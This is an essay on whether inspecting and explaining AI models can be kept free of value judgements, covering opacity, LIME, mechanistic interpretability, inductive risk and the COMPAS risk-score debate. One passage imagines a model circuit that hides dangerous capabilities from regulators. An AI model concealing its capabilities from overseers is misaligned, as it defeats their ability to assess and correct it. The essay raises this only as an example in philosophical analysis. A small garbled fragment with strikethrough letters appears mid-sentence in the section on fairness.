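# Whether the inspectability of AI models can be separated from value judgements

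## What inspecting a model means and what a value judgement is

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph of a mole or a defendant's criminal record, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. To inspect a model is to find out how it produces its outputs. A model's inspectability is how well people can do this and check what others tell them about the model. Doctors want to know when to rely on a diagnosis, defendants want to know why a score counted against them, and engineers want to find and repair faults.

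People disagree about whether this work involves ethics. In *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI*, Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans (2022) write that people who call for fair and just AI often also want to turn opaque models into "glass boxes" that are open to inspection, yet transparency and explainability are usually left to the technical domain and the philosophy of science. This leaves the ethics of AI largely cut off from its epistemology, the study of what people can know about it and how. Russo and colleagues reject this separation and would bring values into every stage of a model's life, from design to assessment.

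On the separation view, people can inspect and explain a model without making moral, social or political judgements; on the entanglement view, they cannot. A hospital that accepts the separation view can ask its engineers to explain how a model works, then debate the ethics with the facts settled. If the entanglement view is right, the engineers have already made moral choices in their explanation, perhaps without noticing.

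### Why having the weights is not enough

Most of the models at issue are built by machine learning. Engineers write a learning algorithm and give it many examples, and the algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. *Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, describes training as finding a function *f* that predicts a variable of interest *Y* from input data *X*. The trained model is that function, and its weights determine which function it is.

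The perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958, shows what weights do. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and returns one if the sum exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. For example, a perceptron might have two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either zero or one, with both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 1.5. It returns one when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are one, so it computes the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 0.5 it computes OR. Anyone who knows the two weights and the threshold knows what this network does and why.

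Modern networks have many layers of units and vastly more weights. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel considers what an observer would learn from having all the weights. At least in a smaller network, the observer could follow an image through every layer and work out the final classification. But this would not show why the network classified the image correctly, how much each unit contributed, or why another network might classify it differently.

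Creel argues that slowing a complex process down would not be enough to make it transparent. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had suggested that it would be, if a human could then examine each step. But speed is not the main problem, in Creel's view. Checking a long computer-aided proof line by line could take more than a lifetime, and a reader who finished might still not see how the steps work together. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton asks for something more modest, that a person be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that one traceable path does not make a whole program transparent, since the only easy path might be the one where the program fails at once and prints an error message.

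*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* lists intentional concealment and technical illiteracy, as well as size, as sources of opacity. COMPAS, which predicts for US courts whether a defendant will be arrested again, is proprietary, so concealment alone would keep outsiders from studying it. Publishing a large network and teaching people the technical skills to read it would remove the first two sources, but its size would still make it opaque. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, accordingly criticise the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works.

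The philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes training opacity from inference opacity. A model has training opacity when experts cannot say how the training data led to its weights. Learning algorithms are so sensitive that changing the order of the examples can alter the result. A model has inference opacity when experts cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. A model can have training opacity without inference opacity. For example, a short list of rules may be easy to read even though nobody can reconstruct how the algorithm arrived at it.

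The word "opacity" also causes some confusion because, as Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, it can refer to a property of the system or to the situation of the people trying to know it. Humphreys's later definition uses the second meaning, so that a process is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. If opacity were a property of the system, like its number of layers, engineers would only need to measure it. But if it depends on a person and a purpose, somebody has to specify whose knowledge counts and what it is for, and defenders of the entanglement view will look for a value judgement there.

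### Functional, structural and run transparency

Creel asks what skilled people with full access to a system may still not know about it. She distinguishes three forms of transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Genetic programming often fails to provide it. The computer keeps a pool of candidate programs, runs them on a task, swaps and randomly mutates pieces of the most successful ones, and repeats the process. The resulting program may perform well but be so long and unintuitive that its makers cannot say what procedure it follows. Machine learning in general involves both a learning algorithm that engineers write and a procedure that training produces, and engineers can fully understand the first while barely understanding the second.

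Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The scientists had known which calculation they wanted but not how the software performed it.

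Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. In one of Creel's examples, researchers send telescopes up on balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the measurements. Nobody could discover this by reading the program. Her other example, from criminal justice, is risk scores that use the number of prior arrests to predict reoffending. Where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, that difference affects the score. The algorithm and the code may both be correct, so an inspector can find the fault only by asking how the data were produced.

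Creel argues that a person can have any one of these forms without the others, and that people should seek the form their task requires. The question "Is this model transparent?" is therefore incomplete. An inspector who cares only whether the code does what its designers intended may approve a risk score that an inspector concerned with racial bias would reject, even if neither has misread the code.

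### Ways of explaining a model

The simplest way to get an inspectable model is to build it to be inspectable from the start. Researchers call such models interpretable by design. For example, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has proposed a model for predicting rearrest that consists of three rules and uses only a person's age and number of past crimes. Because the rules are the model itself, they cannot misdescribe how it works, and a defendant could check the result by hand.

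Other methods leave a complex model as it is and explain it afterwards. A well-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It fits a linear model, in effect a weighted sum, to the pattern of the complex model's predictions. Suppose a diagnostic system returns "flu" without an explanation. LIME can give the doctor a short list of the symptoms that counted for and against that diagnosis. But the list comes from the linear model, which may not match the diagnostic system, so someone has to check the faithfulness of such explanations, meaning how closely they match what the original model actually does.

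Mechanistic interpretability is research on the internal workings of trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes it as the search for a network's mechanisms, meaning its parts, their activities and the causal relations among them. Researchers disable a component, replace its activity or push that activity in some direction, and observe the effect on the output. They often describe the parts as features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something outside the network, such as a vertical edge or the Golden Gate Bridge. These explanations also come after training, but researchers make them for one another, as hypotheses to test and refine, whereas LIME's list is for a doctor who has to decide about a patient.

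An argument that works for one of these approaches may therefore fail for another. For example, finding a hidden choice in how LIME fits its linear model shows nothing about Rudin's three rules. Somebody made the corresponding choices for those rules earlier, when deciding which two facts about a defendant the model would use.

### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

In this debate, a value is a consideration that motivates or justifies a choice. A value judgement assigns weight to such considerations. The claim that patients fear a missed cancer more than a needless biopsy is factual, and a survey could test it. Someone who sets a model's alarm threshold low because they consider a missed cancer worse is making a value judgement.

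Some value judgements are not moral. For example, a scientist who prefers the more accurate of two theories relies on a value, and this is compatible with the separation view. The dispute therefore requires a distinction between two kinds of value. In *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* (2010), the philosopher Daniel Steel gives a widely used distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Epistemic values promote the attainment of truths. Some do so intrinsically, because having the quality either amounts to attaining truth or is necessary for a statement to be true. Others do so extrinsically, by helping people find the truth. Non-epistemic values are all other values, including moral, social, political and commercial goods.

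Accuracy is the clearest case of an intrinsically epistemic value, because a model's predictions are accurate when they are mostly true. But measuring accuracy can involve value judgements. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, discusses research on racial bias in US police stops that used records of each driver's race as the officer had perceived it. The researchers suggested that self-reports, or a third person's judgement from the licence photograph, might introduce fewer errors. Calling one of these the correct label means taking a position on what race is, and Sullivan holds that social and political values bear on that.

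Simplicity is harder to classify. A theory need not be simple to be true, since the world is not simple. Steel counts simplicity as an extrinsic epistemic value, as Varghese (2022) explains in *Epistemic Priority or Aims of Research?*, but Grote and Buchholz point out that philosophers have had great trouble justifying even this classification. A simple model may also have a commercial advantage because it is cheaper to run. Critics of the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values use such cases to argue that it has no clear boundary, since the same quality can be epistemic in one setting and non-epistemic in another.

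Fairness looks like a plain case of a non-epistemic value, since a lending model does not become truer by treating applicants fairly. Yet concern for fairness can lead people to the truth. Sullivan describes a model that beat dermatologists at telling melanoma from healthy moles but was accurate only on white skin. A hospital that tests the model on darker skin for the sake of equal treatment will learn that the model does not detect melanoma in general. Did fairness then act as an extrinsic epistemic value? Varghese notes that Steel's extrinsic category is broad enough to take in many values that philosophers have traditionally called non-epistemic. The better answer, I̶n̶ ̶

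in a case like this, is to look at the role a value plays. Fairness gave the hospital a reason to run the test. It gave no reason to believe one result or the other, and the images did that work.

Interpretability has both epistemic and non-epistemic value. Grote and Buchholz class it as an extrinsic epistemic value, because it helps people justify outputs, detect biases and compare a model's workings with human reasoning. Whether it does help is an empirical question. They cite a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people understood a simple model's predictions better but made no better decisions and failed to correct its mistakes. Grote and Buchholz are wary of generalising from such studies, since the participants are rarely experts and have little at stake. Interpretability also serves purposes other than finding truths about the world, as when a defendant uses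 an explanation to contest a decision. A demand for interpretability therefore does not by itself show that ethics has entered the inquiry, because that depends on the purpose of the demand.

Steel uses the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values to argue against the value-free ideal, under which non-epistemic values may guide the choice of questions and the use of results, but not the assessment of evidence. Someone can therefore accept the distinction without accepting the separation view.

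### Four questions in the dispute

People who argue over whether inspection is value-free are often answering different questions. Later sections discuss four of these questions, which need to be kept separate. The melanoma model can illustrate each one.

People's values affect which questions they ask about a model. A hospital may ask why a model flagged one mole, or whether the model works equally well for all patients, and the hospital's moral concerns will affect which question it asks. Hardly anyone denies this, and the value-free ideal explicitly allows it, so no number of such examples refutes the separation view.

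Values may also determine how much evidence is enough. Once the hospital has settled on its question and an engineer has an explanation of the model's output, someone must still decide when the explanation's faithfulness has been tested enough. Sullivan argues that non-epistemic values matter even when the question is fixed, because greater inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, calls for more transparency. This is much stronger than the claim that values determine which question to ask.

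Values enter the content of an explanation if a moral judgement forms part of what the explanation asserts, or decides between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits inside a model that conceal information. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and directs the user to emergency care. An engineer could describe all three in the same neutral terms, stating what information each circuit suppresses and when. Someone who thinks inspection can be separated from value judgements will say that this description is the explanation and that the moral judgement comes afterwards. That position is harder to defend if the engineer's report calls the circuits "deceptive", since many readers will take that word as an accusation.

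Whether ethicists and engineers can work separately is a question about organising work, and the answers to the other three questions do not settle it. Grote and Buchholz describe a common division of labour in which epistemologists make sure that a model meets some standard of knowledge, while ethicists weigh the value choices behind the trade-offs. If values do set the standard of evidence, an ethics board might still fix that standard in advance and leave the testing to engineers. The hospital may also want an ethicist present when the engineers decide which patients' images to test, even if values never affect the content of an explanation.

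## The case for keeping inspection technical

A model is a mathematical function, and people can describe a function correctly or incorrectly whatever they think of its use. Defenders of the separation view can build an argument on this in four steps:

1. A model's weights and input determine what it computes.
2. An explanation of the model is true or false of that computation.
3. Values enter only when people choose the question and when they act on the answer.
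4. So inspection itself needs no value judgement.

The third premise matters most, because the first two establish only that there is a fact to find. People may still disagree on moral grounds about how much evidence is enough to say they have found it. Whether a defendant committed a crime is also a fact, but courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A defender of the separation view has to show either that the standard of proof for inspecting a model doesn't depend on a similar moral judgement, or that someone else can set that standard before the engineer starts work.

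### What the weights settle

The first premise is hard to dispute. Two copies of a network with the same layers and weights compute the same output from the same input. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions because the program uses random numbers to pick its words, but these numbers can count as part of the input.

Even a network with many millions of weights is a closed system of operations that a computer can carry out. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, calls such a system tractable and borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" to describe it. He stresses that tractability gives an inspector very little. A model is intelligible if an expert can inspect it piece by piece, and fathomable if a person can take in the whole of it at once. A long list of rules is usually intelligible but not fathomable, while a deep network is neither. So there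 is always a fact about what the model computes, though it may be one that nobody can grasp.

A small invented model shows what the second premise means. Suppose a risk model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.3*p* + 0.05*n*

where *p* is 1 for people who live in a certain postcode and 0 for everyone else, and *n* is the number of earlier incidents on a person's record. The model flags anyone who scores above 0.5. A person from that postcode with four incidents scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the model flags them. At any other address the same person would have scored 0.3. It is therefore true that the model flagged this person because of the postcode, in the sense that it would not have done so otherwise. Someone who thinks it wrong to judge people by their address has no reason to think this statement false.

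In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong about everything. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that false but convincing explanations lead people to trust AI without good grounds. According to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

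COMPAS, an American model that predicts rearrest, is a real example. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that depended on race, and on that basis accused COMPAS of doing the same. According to an article in the trade magazine JPT, however, outsiders do not know whether COMPAS uses race as an input, although it may well use variables that correlate with race. ProPublica's explanation of how COMPAS computes its scores could therefore be false even if its complaint about unequal treatment was justified. This is good evidence for the second premise, because it shows that whether an accusation is true is a separate question from whether it has moral merit.

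Simplified explanations complicate the case for keeping inspection technical. People often explain a chess program by treating it as a player who wants to win and knows the rules, which does not describe its calculations. Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, provided that people can use them to track how the system behaves. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) cites the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who holds that social considerations influence when a simplification is "true enough" to explain something. If Potochnik is right, judging whether a simplified explanation is good involves more than comparing it with the computation.

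A defender of separation can reply that the engineer should report the size of the error. The statement "This rule agrees with the model on 94 of 100 test cases" is exactly true, and the engineer can make it without deciding whether 94 is enough. On this view, the person who wanted the explanation must decide that.

### The value-free ideal and its defenders

The third premise applies the value-free ideal, an old doctrine about science, to AI. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces the ideal to the sociologist Max Weber and quotes a modern version from Reiss and Sprenger, on which scientists should try to minimise the influence of contextual (roughly, non-epistemic) values when they gather evidence and assess theories. The ideal is about what scientists should do, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Arguments for it therefore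 give people a reason to hope that the separation view, which is about what inspectors can do, is true, but they don't prove it.

*Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright 2017) reconstructs the arguments of the American sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois. In 1898 Du Bois wrote that science has "but one simple aim: the discovery of truth". He thought society supports science because democracies need reliable information to make policy and reform themselves. But he also thought that scientists who made reform their immediate aim would probably neither find the truth nor bring about the reform.

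His main example was how American historians had written about the Civil War and Reconstruction, the period that followed it. In 1935 he accused them of bending the historical record to promote social harmony and influence later policy. He sympathised with Black historians who had answered these accounts, but he wrote that their work, too, suffered from partisanship and a desire to prove a case.

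Engineers inspecting a model that their company wants to sell may stop looking once they have the answer they hoped for, and so may campaigners inspecting a model that they want to ban. According to the argument from wishful thinking, hoping that a model is fair is no evidence that it is, so inspectors should keep their hopes out of the assessment.

The argument is sound, but it does not justify excluding every non-epistemic value. An engineer who asks for more tests before calling a model safe, because a mistake could kill a patient, is not believing something because it would be pleasant. On Bright's reading, Du Bois ruled out the engineer's reasoning too, since he thought it wrong to change the standard of evidence for a claim according to the effects of asserting it. Later in life he expressed some regret about this ideal. He compared himself to a bridge-builder forced to build across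 a stream before testing the materials, because the problems he studied needed action before the research was complete.

It is also unclear whether inspectors who care only about truth would find more of it. Bright contrasts Du Bois with the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that a theory is better justified if it survives criticism from many perspectives, and that scientists with different values supply those perspectives. If she is right, a team with both the company's engineer and the campaigner might catch errors that a neutral team would miss. Du Bois could answer that accurate research is of little use in a democracy if the public does not trust it, and that people distrust researchers with a political programme. Bright considers this a serious challenge to Longino's position, but says Du Bois never adequately justified the claim about what the public trusts.

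The other main argument for the ideal is that experts have no mandate to settle moral questions for others. Du Bois held that experts should decide the technique of education but not its purpose. He supported votes for women because no man could know women's wants as well as women themselves. Bright takes this to be an argument about knowledge, because a scientist who decides what to report by weighing the likely harms substitutes one person's experience for that of many. Others, including the philosopher Gregor Betz, object on moral grounds to unelected scientists making such decisions. An engineer who leaves a small effect of postcode out of a report to a court, believing that it would only cause alarm, has made a decision that belonged to the court.

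Betz wants scientists to hedge their conclusions so that policy makers can see every position the evidence allows. Richard Jeffrey had earlier made the related suggestion that scientists report probabilities and leave it to others to accept hypotheses. An engineer could follow Betz's proposal by listing the tests that an explanation passed and failed. Betz presents the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the example to follow. A reply to him, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the panel must "translate" claims, and that the usual criticism of the value-free ideal still applies to its work.

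According to *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), the value-free ideal allowed supporters of government by experts to present their decisions as science and so keep them out of public argument. These supporters distinguished risk assessment, the scientific task of estimating how likely and how large a hazard is, from risk management, the political task of choosing a policy. A hospital that has its engineers explain a model before its ethicists debate it would divide the work the same way. This division keeps moral choices with the people entitled to make them if the engineers make none themselves, but it hides any that the engineers do make. The argument about mandates therefore supports the separation view only if we assume the view is correct.

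### Different people ask different questions

Much apparent disagreement about explanations comes from people asking different questions. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, analyses this using the example of a model that estimates whether loan applicants will repay. He takes his classification of questions from David Marr, who studied how brains and machines process information. People can ask what a system does, why and how it does it, and where in the system this happens. For Zednik, "why" questions are about how the model's inputs and outputs relate to features of the world, such as people's incomes. The table shows how he matches questions to people, using categories from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues.

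| Person | Main question | Something they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller who enters the data | What? | The format in which the system takes a date of birth |
| Bank employee who decides on the loan | Why? | That an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk |
| Applicant | Why? | Which factors, such as a low income, led to a refusal |
| Past applicant whose records trained the model | Why? | Which personal information the system represents |
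| Regulator or lawyer | Why? | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Software engineer | How? | Which internal variables to change to alter the result |

Zednik adopts Humphreys's account of opacity, in which a system is opaque to a particular person, so removing the opacity requires finding facts that suit that person's role. An applicant, for example, may learn nothing useful from a list of weights. Zednik also holds that many explanations of the same system are equally legitimate, just as physical, mathematical and psychological accounts of a person's behaviour can all be correct. The explanations differ in how useful they are to someone. This fits the separation view, because a person's goals determine only which of the correct explanations they need.

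Zednik recounts a story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A heatmap, an image that highlights the pixels most responsible for an output, would probably have picked out the clouds. Zednik imagines commanders, tank crews and war-crimes investigators all wanting to know what the network had relied on, and the answer would be the same for all of them even though their reasons for asking are very different.

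Critics reply that people want more from an explanation than a true answer to their question. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, report that earlier research treats satisfying people's interests, expectations and demands as a main aim of the field. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that Zednik's framework, which is built on what different people need to know, leaves out the social and moral values that affect whether an explanation is acceptable. The objection succeeds if "acceptable" means more than true and relevant to the question, as it seems to in some of Sullivan's cases.

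### Explanations that serve understanding, trust or sales

Amazon tells customers that it is recommending a product because people who bought one item also bought another. Sullivan asks what this statement is for. If it is meant to help customers understand the recommendation system, it must be true, or true enough, and it gives far too little detail. If it is meant to make customers trust Amazon, the company can test different wordings and ask people how much they trust it. If it is meant to sell more products, Amazon can count purchases. For trust and sales, it doesn't matter whether the statement is faithful to the model, and Amazon can find wording that works even if the model is opaque.

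Sullivan concludes that the standard for a good explanation depends on its purpose, that some purposes are non-epistemic, and that somebody has to choose among them. This is correct and consistent with the third premise, because choosing a purpose is part of choosing the question. Once Amazon has decided that it wants more sales, for example, an experiment can establish which wording sells more. An engineer can check the wording against the system if Amazon instead wants customers to understand it.

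Someone who separates inspection from value judgements may also deny that a sentence written to sell things is an explanation. If inspecting a model means finding out how it works, a text that can sell things whether or not it describes the model faithfully is advertising. This seems right, but customers see the same short sentence whatever its purpose, so they cannot tell whether it had to be faithful or only persuasive. Anyone who relies on an explanation therefore needs to know what its author wanted it to do.

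### The same postcode in a clinic and a court

Sullivan compares COMPAS with HRisk+, a medical model she invented, and keeps the purpose the same in both cases, which is to understand a decision. HRisk+ estimates people's risk of certain cancers, and doctors use it to choose patients for trials or extra screening. Like COMPAS, it is owned by a company that will not disclose the algorithm, and it is opaque because of how it was built. Critics say COMPAS uses features such as a person's postcode, and HRisk+ uses the postcode too. In Sullivan's example, living in a certain area raises the risk of arrest because of how the police work there, and it raises the risk of cancer because the area contains an old toxic waste site.

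Sullivan thinks a doctor gives a satisfactory explanation by telling a patient that a model selected them for screening because people in their postcode have more cancer. She thinks a judge does not give one by telling a prisoner that parole is refused because people in their postcode reoffend more, even if both explanations are true. The prisoner can fairly answer that the decision should depend on what they would do, not on what similar people might do. Sullivan adds that nobody would be surprised if a doctor chose a treatment because it had worked for the patient's identical twin, but a judge could not justify a sentence by what the prisoner's twin had done. In her view, the judge's explanation must connect the statistics to facts about the prisoner and to norms of justice, so non-epistemic values help determine what an acceptable explanation contains.

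The small formula given earlier can stand in for both the clinic's model and the court's, though neither would be so simple. In the clinic, *n* is the number of abnormal test results, and in the court it is the number of arrests. The arithmetic is the same, and in both cases it is true that the person would have scored 0.3 at another address. The prisoner can accept this and still object that a postcode is a bad reason for keeping someone in prison.

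The philosopher Maya Krishnan separates the causal explanation of an output from its justification, according to *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper. Someone who asks a person why they gave an answer does not want to hear which of their neurons fired. Similarly, tracing how a network turns an input into an output may give no information about whether the output is justified. A separatist can say that the engineer owes the prisoner the causal explanation and the judge owes the justification. Sullivan's judge fails to provide that justification, which is not a fault in the inspection.

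I think this reply works, if inspection means finding out how the model works.

Keeping inspection technical does limit what it can deliver. People often call for explainable AI so that defendants can contest decisions, but to do that, defendants need the judge's reasons as well as the engineer's account of the model.

Sullivan also argues that a court needs to know more about its model than a clinic does. American judges are not allowed to base sentences on race or on various proxies for it, whereas in medicine the use of race is contested but some consider it predictively useful. Anyone explaining a COMPAS score must therefore find out whether postcode acts as a proxy for race. She notes that two people may both ask "Why this decision?" when only one of them belongs to a group that often suffers from bias and wants to know whether bias played a part.

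On the separation view, these two people have asked different questions, and each has a factual answer. But "Does the postcode stand in for race?" could mean three things: that an observer can predict people's race from their postcodes, that the model's scores would change if policing were the same everywhere, or that the designers chose the variable because of its link with race. An engineer could investigate each one and might get three different answers. If the court does not say which it means, the engineer has to ask, report on all three, or choose one on the court's behalf, and only the last option puts the engineer's own values into the work.

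### Interpretability as a means

Krishnan argues more broadly that people should not treat interpretability as a goal in itself. She finds the term unclear because calling a model understandable does not specify whether people should understand its prediction, its inner workings or the justification for its output. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as fairness or privacy, which they might achieve in other ways. A bank could look for discrimination by comparing its decisions on similar applicants from different groups, without examining the model's inner workings. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

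Ross (2022) also argues, in *AI and the expert*, that people value transparency mainly as a proxy for trustworthiness. Someone in the path of a hurricane can reasonably evacuate on a forecaster's advice without understanding the forecast. If people can establish by other means that an opaque model deserves trust, using it may be ethically acceptable. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity in medical models as a problem insofar as it may stop them from working reliably in new settings or stop doctors from making good decisions with them.

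If interpretability is only a means, that gives some support to the view that it can be separated from value judgements. A thermometer is a means to health, but nobody needs a theory of health to read one. Engineers can likewise ask whether an inspection method works, while the moral argument concentrates on the ends. But an instrument's purpose also determines how accurate it has to be. A thermometer that is off by half a degree may be accurate enough for a bath but not for a premature baby, because an error could do the baby more harm. How accurate an explanation of a model has to be may also depend on the harm an error would do.

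### Holding the question fixed

Separatists have answered all of Sullivan's cases by saying that once the question, the audience and the purpose are fixed, the answer is factual. This reply is convincing for the shop and the postcode. But if separatists may reclassify every value judgement that turns up during an inspection as part of the question, nothing could count against the third premise, and people would learn nothing from it about how inspection works. To have content, the premise must mean that someone can state the question before the inspection begins and that engineers can then answer it without further moral choices.

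Suppose a court asks whether a defendant would have received a lower score at another address, and says what it will use the answer for. Two engineers run the same tests and agree on every result. One considers the explanation established, while the other wants more tests because the defendant's freedom is at stake. Or both find that two explanations fit the results equally well, and one engineer prefers the explanation that the defendant could more easily use in an appeal. The third premise holds if engineers can report the results and leave such choices to the court. If they have to make such a choice before they can report anything, inspection involves value judgements even after the question is fixed, and the argument for the separation view fails.

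## How the cost of error sets the transparency required

No number of tests can rule out every error in an explanation of a model, so someone eventually has to stop testing and accept or reject the explanation. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision requires a moral judgement, which scientists make as part of their scientific work.

### Rudner's argument

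Rudner thought it a weak argument for values in science that scientists choose their problems or have human prejudices. He wanted one that would apply even to an unprejudiced scientist working on a fixed question:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
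4. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want to be much surer about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded a higher one.

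The argument does not apply to every inspection. The second premise fails if a risk score is a short published formula, because anyone can calculate what a person would have scored at another address. It also fails for Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest. But an explanation of a large network usually simplifies the network or covers inputs that nobody has tried, and in either case it could be wrong despite passing every test so far.

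### Deriving the threshold

Henschen's *How Strong Is The Argument From Inductive Risk* restates Rudner's argument in terms of probability. A scientist accepts a hypothesis only after assigning it a probability and judging that probability high enough, and elementary decision theory shows how high it must be.

Accepting the claim "this explanation is faithful" means treating it as established, and rejecting it means declining to do so. Let *A* be the loss from accepting the claim when it is false, and *R* the loss from rejecting it when it is true.

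| | The explanation is faithful | The explanation is not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | No loss | *A* |
| Reject | *R* | No loss |

If the claim has probability *p*, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected loss of *pR*. A person who wants to keep the expected loss low should accept the claim when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which is the same as *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

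Suppose the tests give the claim a probability of 0.8. If both mistakes are equally bad (*A* = *R* = 1), the threshold is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.2 from accepting the claim and 0.8 from rejecting it, so the engineer should accept it. If a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection (*A* = 19, *R* = 1), the threshold rises to 0.95. The expected loss from accepting rises to 3.8 while the loss from rejecting stays at 0.8, so the engineer should reject the claim on the same evidence.

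The threshold depends only on the ratio of *A* to *R*, so making both mistakes a hundred times worse does not change it. This result is often summarised as "higher stakes require more evidence", which is therefore not quite right. Higher stakes can even lower the threshold. If the claim is that a model is leaking patients' records, ignoring a true warning may be far worse than acting on a false one. With *A* = 1 and *R* = 19, a probability just above 0.05 is enough to justify acting on the warning.

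But engineers usually have a third option, which is to test more. Suppose a further test would settle the matter at a cost of 1. When *A* = *R* = 1, the test costs more than the expected loss of 0.2 that it would prevent. When *A* = *R* = 100, accepting the claim now has an expected loss of 20, so the test is worth running. High stakes on both sides therefore justify a more thorough inspection even though they do not change the threshold.

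### Choices made before anyone accepts a claim

Rudner's argument concerns the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends it to earlier choices about which methods to use and how to record and interpret data. She takes her examples from experiments that tested whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Regulators used the results to set limits on human exposure.

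The toxicologists had to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as a real effect. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needless costs for industry, and missed effects lead to weak regulation that harms public health. More rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

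Pathologists also had to decide how to classify what they saw. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in female rats. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three examinations produced different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its regulation after their results came out. Pathologists who classify more borderline growths as malignant will miss fewer cancers but report more that do not exist. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would have helped, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, which could have revealed the dose anyway.

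Douglas argues that values may play an indirect role in science, by helping to decide which mistake to risk when the evidence is unclear. She does not allow them a direct role in deciding what is true, so a pathologist may not call a growth malignant because they want stricter regulation. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that this distinction breaks down. It is certainly hard to enforce, since a pathologist who settles every doubtful case in the client's favour can describe this as a considered view about risk.

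An engineer inspecting a model will also meet doubtful cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its skin-cancer model relies on the mole or on something else in the photograph, and the engineer makes heatmaps for 100 images. In 70 of them the highlighted area lies on the mole, in 10 it lies elsewhere, and in 20 it covers the edge of the mole and some of the surrounding skin. The engineer could report 70 successes or 90. If the hospital had asked for 80, the result would depend on how the engineer counted the doubtful images. The engineer can report all three numbers here, but a long inspection involves too many small choices to report them all.

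### Evidence about the model and evidence about the world

Sullivan applies Rudner's argument to models that people use to explain phenomena. The philosopher Justin Biddle had already listed value-laden trade-offs in building models, and Sullivan adds the decision to accept that a finished model explains something. She adopts the common view that a model explains when it captures how one thing depends on another in the world. Someone therefore has to judge what the model relies on and whether the world works that way, and could be wrong about either.

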